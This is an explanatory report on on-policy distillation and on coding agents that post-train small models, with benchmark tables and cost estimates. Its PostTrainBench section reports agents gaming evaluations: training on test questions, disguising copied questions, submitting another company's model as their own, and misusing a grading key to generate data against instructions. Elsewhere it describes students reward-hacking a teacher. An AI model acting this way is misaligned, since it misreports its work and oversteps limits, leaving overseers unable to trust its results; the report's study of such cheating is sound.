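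In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL and treated the teacher's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. Each token's reward included the scores of all the tokens after it, since an early choice affects everything that follows. As a result, small students learned to write degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They also learned to give empty answers, because the average score per token is never above zero, as in the table, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Gu and colleagues corrected for length and let the teacher influence which tokens the student wrote during training.

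A simpler recipe made the method popular. In October 2025, *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the American AI company Thinking Machines, showed that developers could adapt existing reinforcement learning software to this method by changing about one line. Each token's reward is its own score, ln(p/q), and ignores later tokens, because including them did not help in practice. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", since a low divergence always means that the teacher would probably have behaved in the same way. The repeated phrases in *MiniLLM* show that this guarantee is limited by how well the teacher judges text it would never have written.

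### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

To test the method, Alibaba took a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had finished off-policy distillation and trained it further on mathematics and coding problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and its last row shows how much computing the further training took. The rows marked "64 attempts" count a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded.

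| Test | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, 64 attempts | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, 64 attempts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
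| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the GPU hours. *Qwen3 Technical Report* concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, while the teacher extended the range of problems it could solve. It bases this on the 64-attempt scores, which rose only with distillation. That evidence is thin, because each AIME has 30 problems and the increase on each was just one problem.

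The released small models were strong for their size. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 72.6% of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student. It scored lower than that student on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at 55.9% against 62.1%. Qwen3 also had newer and much larger pretraining data, so on-policy distillation explains only part of the small models' performance. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 10.7% on AIME. Alibaba used the same two-phase recipe for the small versions of its image-reading models, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

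### What the savings consist of

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own tools and worked out costs in more detail. It fine-tuned Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 reasoning traces, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and then compared ways of getting to 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps and 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, half of them for the teacher's scoring. Continuing with fine-tuning would have taken about two million traces in total. The saving depends on what one counts:

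- about 9 times, if the traces already exist and cost nothing
- about 18 times in GPU hours, because the teacher's scoring runs efficiently in parallel
- about 30 times, if the teacher would have to write the traces first

All three figures depend on an extrapolation. Thinking Machines fine-tuned on up to 400,000 traces and assumed that the score would keep rising at the same rate up to two million.

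Thinking Machines also compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning. It trained the base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. Each step also used less computation, so distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

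Most of this comes from how much information each attempt provides. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each attempt earns a single right-or-wrong reward, which carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt is. Under GRPO, described in the previous section, every token in the attempt also receives the same credit or blame. If a solution fails because of one bad step, training discourages the sound steps before it just as much, and only many more attempts can show which step was at fault. A teacher's scores show this from a single attempt. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, while the wrong final answer received almost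 no penalty because it followed predictably from the rest.

In principle the information grows with the number of tokens, but the real advantage is smaller because the two models already agree at many positions. Scoring each token also lets the software reuse prompts many times and stop an attempt early, since the scores don't depend on a final answer. In one test, Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME, though anyone inspecting the training set would have found only that one question about a limit.

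Distillation doesn't reduce the computation needed to discover a skill. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search that spends most of its computation trying out strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to the strategy it finds. The 50-to-100-fold comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Qwen3's 1,800 GPU hours likewise exclude the training of the teacher, which Alibaba wanted anyway.

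### When a better teacher does not help

In the most systematic study of failures, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested two teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One was the 7B model distilled from R1, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. The 7B model was slightly better at mathematics, but the student learned nothing from it. Learning from JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap in score between the student and that teacher.

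Their explanation is that DeepSeek had trained the 1.5B and 7B models on the same traces, so both had learned the same way of reasoning and the 7B model was only better at carrying it out, whereas JustRL-1.5B had learned something new. To check this, Li, Zuo and colleagues made JustRL-1.5B the student instead of the teacher. When its own earlier version was the teacher, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to about the same level when the 7B model was the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B had at the start. In on-policy distillation, the student evidently copies its teacher's habits of reasoning whether or not they improve its results, so a teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to what the student will learn from it.

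A teacher can also be too different from its student. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model learned more from a 4-billion-parameter teacher whose likely next tokens resembled its own than from another of the same size and similar ability. Fine-tuning the student first on 200,000 answers from the less compatible teacher improved the result considerably. Qwen3's recipe also starts with off-policy distillation. Song and Zheng explain that this matters for the version that scores only the student's own tokens, because a low score discourages a token without indicating a better one. A student that almost never writes the teacher's preferred token therefore gets little direct push towards it.

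Long answers are a harder problem. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results when they limited answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training eventually became unstable, first at the ends of the answers and then progressively earlier. They then had the teacher take over from the student partway through long solutions. After 1,000 tokens of the student's work, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. By then the student's text had presumably gone too far wrong, or become too unlike the teacher's own, for the teacher to continue it successfully, so the teacher's scores were probably of little use too. These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and larger teachers may cope better, but tasks for AI agents often run to far more than 16,000 tokens.

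### Merging specialists of the same size

During 2026 developers began using the method for a different purpose. Training one model to be good at everything is difficult because skills learned in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model shows this effect on a small scale. Its last two stages of post-training raised its score on an instruction-following test from 73.0 to 85.0, but lowered its scores on AIME 2024 from 83.8 to 81.4 and on LiveCodeBench from 68.4 to 65.7. Alibaba accepted these losses to make the model more versatile.

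The merging of specialists, which the previous section mentioned for DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, is a way around this problem. DeepSeek's specialists cover fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each specialist starts from the same base model and goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single student then writes answers to prompts from every field, and the specialists score them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which applies the same idea to models that handle images as well as text, writes the loss in a form equivalent to

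L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ KL(q ‖ p₍ₖ₍ᵢ₎₎)

Here *i* indexes the prompts, *t* indexes the tokens of each answer, N is the total number of tokens, and *k(i)* is the specialist teacher for prompt *i*, such as the coding teacher for a coding prompt.

The name of this technique, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Hugging Face notes that the teachers are useful because they are specialised, not because they are larger. They share the student's base model, which should also help with the compatibility that Li, Zuo and colleagues found important.

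Developers disagree about how much of each teacher's output to use. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary because it considers scores for single tokens too noisy and liable to make training unstable. With Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, one answer of 10,000 tokens would involve 1.5 billion probabilities from the teacher. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek avoids storing them by saving the teacher's last internal state at each position and recalculating the probabilities when needed. But Li, Zuo and colleagues found that scoring only the written token worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens at each position. They used one teacher and a small student, and comparing the whole vocabulary may matter more with many teachers.

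Song and Zheng warn that merging specialists into one student can leave it without some of their strengths, even when each specialist works well as a teacher.

### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Zhipu's GLM-5 went through several successive rounds of reinforcement learning, and a final round of distillation from an earlier version restored abilities that had weakened along the way. Thinking Machines measured this effect on a smaller scale by training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its own company documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, on prompts unrelated to the documents, brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further to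 41%.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. It added a hint about the desired behaviour to the teacher's prompt, and trained the student, which had no hint, to match the teacher's probabilities. After training, the model behaves as if the hint were in its prompt. The extra information can also be a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on a failed attempt.

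For agents, training entirely on the student's own actions may be a mistake. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, tested self-distillation with three models on four kinds of task, such as online shopping and office work. The teacher was the same model with written guidance about the task. They varied whether the student or the teacher took the earlier actions, and which of them wrote the current one. All the combinations greatly improved on the untrained model, but the fully on-policy one, in which the student did both, was the least successful in all 12 settings. In 10 of them, the best combination had the student take the earlier actions and the teacher write the current one. On the shopping task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 73.3% of the time after this training, and 58.9% after fully on-policy training.

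The teacher has trouble recovering from mistakes the student has half made, which explains much of this gap. Gao and colleagues judged 80.2% of the 8B teacher's actions appropriate when it wrote the whole action itself, but 56.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and the first half of the student's action. Mixing in some fully on-policy data still helped, especially late in training.

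### Flagships that are also students

The word "distilled" no longer implies a smaller, cheaper and probably weaker copy of another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was DeepSeek's strongest model at release, and the last main stage of its training was distillation. The company's cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and was pretrained separately on 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same process of training specialists and merging them for the whole series, so both models are distilled.

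A policy that gave distilled models lighter testing because they derive from other models could therefore exempt a company's most capable model from full testing. Merging also creates powerful specialist models that the public never sees. A specialist in coding or agent tasks may be better in its field than the flagship that learned from it, so tests of the flagship would underestimate what the company has available internally. Tests of the specialists can't replace tests of the flagship either, because the flagship may have lost some of their skills and can combine others that no single specialist had all of.

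## Coding agents that train small models: PostTrainBench and Athanor

Distillation takes little computation once a teacher exists, but people still have to find the data, write the training code, decide what to try next and check the results. During 2026, several research groups tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little human help, could do this work. If they can, developers could produce student models much faster, and the people who test models for dangerous abilities would have less time for each one.

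The work has five main parts:

- generating or collecting training data, such as reasoning traces from a teacher
- writing the training code and getting it to run
- deciding which experiments to do
- carrying out the training runs
- evaluating the resulting models

Faster coding reduces the time needed to write programs for data, training and tests. It does much less to reduce the GPU hours needed to generate traces, train models and answer test questions. An agent can reduce those hours mainly by choosing its experiments well, so that it needs fewer.

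### One GPU and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the whole job of training a small model to do better on one test. Each agent received a base model, internet access, a single H100 (a GPU common in data centres) and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or advice. There were 28 combinations of four base models (1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests, and the strongest agents attempted each combination three times. The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions, alter the grading software or start from a different model. Another language model audited the runs, and any run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

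The overall result is a weighted average, in which the weight of test *i* is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

The official score comes from the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. A test counts for more if this post-training raised the score on it by fewer points. The gain was 27.7 points on the science questions of GPQA and 83.5 on function calling (writing correct commands for other software), so GPQA has three times the weight of function calling.

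When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives percentages averaged over the four base models.

| Test | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
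| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The models Opus 4.6 trained averaged three times the base models' score, but less than half the official average. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of what they learned from the agents was probably how to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected that part to be easy. They thought agents would probably need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to approach the official scores.

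Agents sometimes beat a model's official post-trained version on a narrow task. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. However, the agent only had to do well on one test, while Google was building a general assistant.

Nearly all the agents fine-tuned on public datasets, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 coded well but lost more than half of its ten hours to an experiment that was too large. It was training Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions and began with 203,178 examples. The training timed out after 5 hours and 42 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tried again, fixed a missing configuration file and eventually raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's own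 inference cost $4.62.

The agents improved quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later. These models are old by late 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, republishes scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard along with the software each agent used. The software can change the score considerably. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own tools and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. Rank and colleagues plan harder versions of the benchmark with new base models and tests, so scores from different versions will not be directly comparable.

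### Test answers in the training data

Some agents cheated. In an audit of agents added after the first round, Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of contamination. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into a script for "synthetic" examples and in one case disguised them by changing function names. Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished Qwen3 model as its own work after its training attempts failed, which broke a different rule.

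Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and rule-breaking, but the evidence for it is weak. Opus 4.6 was responsible for 12 of the 23 cases, though it had 84 runs, three times as many as the agents that made only one attempt at each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second on the benchmark, had no violations.

In another incident, an agent used a closed model as a teacher, against its instructions. Some of the tests use an OpenAI model as a grader, so the agents had a working key to OpenAI's models and were told to use it only for grading. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a Qwen3 model for creative writing. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. After several more hours of failed attempts, it ran a script that used GPT-4o mini to generate training data. The instruction had probably dropped out of the text the agent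 could read. *PostTrainBench* documents only this case, but the case shows that an agent can turn an ordinary training project into distillation from a closed model without anyone having decided to do so.

More recent models have behaved better in at least one setting. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI auditor look for cheating in research tasks and confirmed each case by hand. They found none in the final submissions of four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They attribute this partly to prompts and software that they designed to discourage cheating and that a hurried company project may lack.

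### Giving agents a procedure

Experienced engineers know many small routines that agents have to work out for themselves. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents such routines as written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating, and planning and logging experiments. For instance, the agent has to look at the test's format before it builds a dataset and read 15 randomly chosen answers after each evaluation. On PostTrainBench's tasks, the procedures raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 23.2% to 26.9% and that of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%. Some of GPT-5.4's gain may be chance, since Rank and colleagues had measured the same model at 20.2% without the procedures, and its score varied by a couple of points from run to run.

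To see which procedures mattered, Yu, Yin and colleagues removed them one at a time while GPT-5.4 trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Procedures available | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 32.6 |
| All except data preparation | 29.1 |
| All except planning and logging | 24.1 |
| All except evaluation | 24.0 |
| All except training | 20.2 |
| None | 26.7 |

Three of the partial sets gave lower scores than no procedures at all, so the procedures seem to depend on each other. For example, removing the training procedure did not make the agent's training commands fail more often, but the agent saved its models in less consistent locations, and more of its evaluation commands then failed.

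Even with every procedure in place, the agent trained and evaluated a model 111 times and kept only 7 improvements. Without planning and logging, it made 30 attempts and kept 2 improvements. Most post-training experiments don't improve the model, but they all use GPU time.

### Four agents, 32 GPUs and four days

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more computation and a broader goal. Athanor, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance and three American universities, runs the training jobs that agents request, scores the resulting models and records everything. In a trial published in October, four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, worked as a team for 104 hours. They were told to raise the average score of the base version of Qwen3-4B on six kinds of task as high as possible. People kept the machines running but gave no research advice.

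The agents could see every answer their models gave on a development suite of six tests. A second suite, which the agents did not know existed, tested the same six abilities with different questions. The table compares the agents' model with two of Alibaba's own versions from July 2025: Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. The rows for single abilities come from the development suite.

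| Test | Base model | Agents' model | Official Instruct | Official Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 8.9 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 62.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 10.3 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 92.5 |
| Code | 20.4 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 74.7 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 74.4 |
| Following instructions | 35.3 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 93.1 |
| Average, development suite | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 80.5 |
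| Average, hidden suite | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and the Instruct version score the same on both suites, within the margin of error, but they have different strengths. Without the multi-step tasks, which take place in a simulated household, the agents' model would be about two points behind on the development suite and one point behind on the hidden one. The agents' model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as the Thinking version does, but the Thinking version scores much higher.

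Zhou and colleagues added these measurements after the trial, with longer answers allowed, because the original limits had cut off the Thinking version's answers. Under the original limits, the agents' model scored 66.1 against Instruct's 66.4, and 46.7 against 48.0 on the hidden suite. Both differences are also within the margin of error.

The whole trial cost about $11,800, with GPU time accounting for $10,800 at rental prices and running the agents for $1,074. The best model passed 60 points within the first day, when the team had spent about $2,400. Progress then slowed, and the last six points cost roughly $8,000 more. The comparison with PostTrainBench is loose, because the team used about 3,000 GPU hours instead of ten and had working starter code for the standard training methods. That code, run unchanged, produced a model that scored 36.4.

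### What the agents contributed

The team's recipe combined known methods. The agents fine-tuned the base model on reasoning traces, used reinforcement learning, and then averaged the parameters of several agents' models. The last step was a form of self-distillation, in which the model wrote four answers to each problem and trained on the shortest correct one. The best development score was 49.7 after fine-tuning, 61.7 after reinforcement learning, 65.5 after averaging and 66.1 after self-distillation.

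The agents did solve real problems. One read its model's failed answers and found that many repeated endlessly. This happened when the model always chose its most probable next token, as it did on most of the tests. Reinforcement learning did not help, because during that training the model drew its tokens at random and rarely got stuck. The agent therefore made the model choose the most probable token each time in a quarter of its practice answers. On a small set of check questions, repetitive answers fell from 86 to 18, and the other agents adopted the change within six hours.

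The agents were less thorough about the data. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning traces, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main source. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures, and no agent ran a controlled comparison with another source. The agents noticed faults of format and length but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One suspected that some of the reference answers were noise and planned to filter them out, but never did. Wrong answers may have had little effect on the test scores, since student models can learn to reason almost as well from wrong solutions as from right ones. But the six tests would not necessarily reveal other faults in the data, and neither suite included a safety test.

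The headline result also needs qualifying because, as the collection's name indicates, its publishers had distilled its traces from a stronger model. Much of the other public data came from stronger models too, although the rules prevented the agents from calling a teacher model themselves. Since Alibaba also distilled its small Qwen3 models, both sides of the comparison are distilled models, and the $11,800 excludes the cost of the teachers and of generating the traces. Using published text also means that anyone with a few thousand dollars can distil a stronger model at second hand.

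### How much faster a project becomes

Neither PostTrainBench nor Athanor timed a team of people on the same task, so neither measures a speed-up. A simple example gives an idea of its size. Suppose that making a student takes 30 days, 12 of which go on engineering, meaning writing and debugging programs. If agents do the engineering ten times faster, those 12 days shrink to 1.2, and the project takes 19.2 days. That is only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 18 days have not changed. In general,

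speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where *f* is the share of the work that gets faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets. Here *f* is 0.4 and *k* is 10. Even with instant engineering the project would take 18 days, a speed-up of 1.67.

In Athanor, the agents spent about 9% of the time thinking or running commands and 87% waiting for jobs. An agent's turn typically took 4 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for a full evaluation and 1.6 hours for a reinforcement learning job. GPUs sat idle waiting for busy agents for less than 1% of GPU hours. Faster agents would therefore have saved little time, but agents that needed fewer experiments would have finished sooner.

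Jaffe and Sherburn measured that ability on eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each AI model decided which experiments to run but could not write code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every model on one H100 and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

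The measure they used is called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs for a score / GPU hours the model needs for the same score

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so a result that takes the expert 40 GPU hours would take the model about 17. Since each task used a single GPU, fewer GPU hours also meant less waiting. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary.

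To apply this to the example, suppose that 14 of the remaining 18 days are GPU time for experiments and 4 are human review.

| Days | By hand | Engineering ten times faster | Better-chosen experiments as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experiments | 14 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Human review | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The 2.7-fold speed-up is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.7 to 3.6 times. The tasks also suited the models because every experiment received a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Also, if a project ends with one long training run, choosing experiments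 better does not shorten that run.

The trend in the compute multiplier may matter more than its current value. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Over both periods, the quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring GPU time, has doubled only about every 15 months. The models are reaching an expert's result sooner and sooner, while their final lead over the expert grows more slowly.

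Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained any component new to the research literature. Doing well at this kind of work apparently doesn't require new ideas, and Athanor's recipe also suggests this.

### OpenAI's research agents

Companies' accounts of their own work are closer to real practice but harder to check. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this. Readers can't work out the speed-up without knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken. Three weeks, for example, would be most of a 30-day project but a small part of a six-month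 one.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's figures show that every category of research activity has grown since the start of 2026, but activity could grow without any reduction in the time spent per model.

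*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at the same time about the dangers of this acceleration. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and supported mandatory safety rules.

### Questions without a score

The word "well-defined" is an important limit on OpenAI's claim. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of the research questions from two unpublished papers, with separate funds for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

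The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. They also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

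The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults when one task was repeated with it, but neither test included Opus 5.5. The result also gives little reason to expect slow progress in making small models, because that is mostly work towards a known score. It is more relevant to testing those models. Finding out whether a new student model has a dangerous ability that no existing test covers is an open-ended question, much closer to the work the agents did badly.

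### What is left for human review

If agents speed up everything except human review, review takes up a larger share of the work. In the example, review still takes 4 days, but the project shrinks from 30 days to 11.3, so review's share rises from 13% to 35%. A team that starts a new project whenever the last one ends would finish 32 students a year instead of 12, and its reviewers would need 129 days instead of 49. If managers cut review in proportion to the rest, each student would get little more than one day of review. Developers can avoid cutting review by hiring more reviewers or by holding models back until review is complete, but either choice would reduce the savings from using agents.

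There is also more to review in each project. Athanor's four agents ran 500 jobs and evaluated 174 versions of the model. The final version descends from 108 datasets that the agents built, which Zhou and colleagues later searched for questions from the hidden suite. They could scan only 61 in full, because 30 had been lost with the machines that held them and 17 exceeded the search's size limits. The missing datasets were mostly reworked copies of public data that had already passed a check, so the scores on the hidden suite are probably sound. But Athanor keeps unusually good records, and a reviewer of an ordinary project would probably have fewer to work from.

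AI auditors can do part of the reading. Jaffe and Sherburn used one to search complete transcripts and logs, and had people check only the cases it flagged. This saves a lot of time, but any cheating the auditor misses goes undiscovered. Reviewers can also start before a project ends. After one day, Athanor's best model was within about six points of its final average, so a team could have begun testing it for dangerous abilities then. The team would still have had to repeat the tests at the end, because the leading model's score on logic puzzles rose from 49 to 65 over the next three days.

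## Price competition and the cheaper versions of Gemini and GPT

Coding agents make student models cheaper to create, but the main commercial reason to distil is that smaller models are cheaper to run. Running costs grow with use, so the more popular a model becomes, the more its developer saves by moving routine work to a smaller one.

### When a student pays for itself

Suppose a large model costs $8 to run per million tokens, and a student that is good enough for most customers costs $2. If making and testing the student costs $30 million, the developer recovers the money after

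$30 million / ($8 − $2 per million tokens) = 5 trillion tokens

The teacher's training cost does not enter this calculation, because the developer has already paid it. Training cost matters when the developer decides whether to train the next teacher. If that teacher would cost $1 billion and have four students that each bring in $150 million of extra profit, its own sales would need to cover only $400 million of that cost.

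Students also take customers from the flagship, but a company that refuses to sell a cheap model may lose those customers to a rival. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that in mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an independent index of ability, at a third of the cost. The two companies' flagship prices have since moved together. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 and $40 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

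### Gemini Flash

Google sells its Gemini models in a large version, Pro, and a smaller and faster one, Flash. The clearest public account of how they are related comes from Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three authors of "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network". He discussed it in February 2026 in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. (The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both quality and cost.)

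Dean said that Google distils Flash from larger models, some of them Pro-sized and others internal models that Google may not intend to release. This is white-box distillation, and the teacher's logits let the student benefit from many passes over the same large dataset. Dean compared it with the work that led to the 2015 paper, when Google had perhaps 50 image classifiers, each specialised in a group of categories such as mammals, and needed to compress them into one model that was practical to run. Today the teacher is usually a single much larger model.

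Dean said that for several generations, each new Flash has been as good as the previous Pro or substantially better. He did not say how much of this was due to distillation, and he also credited improvements in hardware and software. But he was definite that Google needs the large model to make a good small one, so it cannot choose between them. He also valued Flash for its speed, since writing a whole software package takes far more tokens than writing a few lines of code.

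One interviewer put Flash's usage at about 50 trillion tokens, without saying over what period. At that volume, the student model in the earlier example would save $300 million in running costs, ten times what it cost to make.

A company can release a small model before releasing the larger model it was distilled from. Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that by early September 2026 Google had released four Flash models in that period while repeatedly delaying its latest Pro model. Google may have distilled these Flash models from unreleased ones, a practice Dean had described, but the release dates alone cannot show that.

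### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, Sol was the most powerful model, Terra came next and Luna was the cheapest. Since GPT-6, Astra has been the flagship and Sol the mid-priced model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The scores below are from the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, as reported by Artificial Analysis in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

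| Model | Released | Input | Cached input | Output | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 | 1.00 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 8 | 0.40 | 40 | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 57 |

The new Sol costs a quarter as much per token as the new Astra and scores about five points lower. It scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. List prices alone would bring the cost down to 20%, and the rest of the saving could come from shorter answers or from cached input, for which Sol's price is a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. Artificial Analysis gives some of these scores only as differences from other models, so they may be off by a point.

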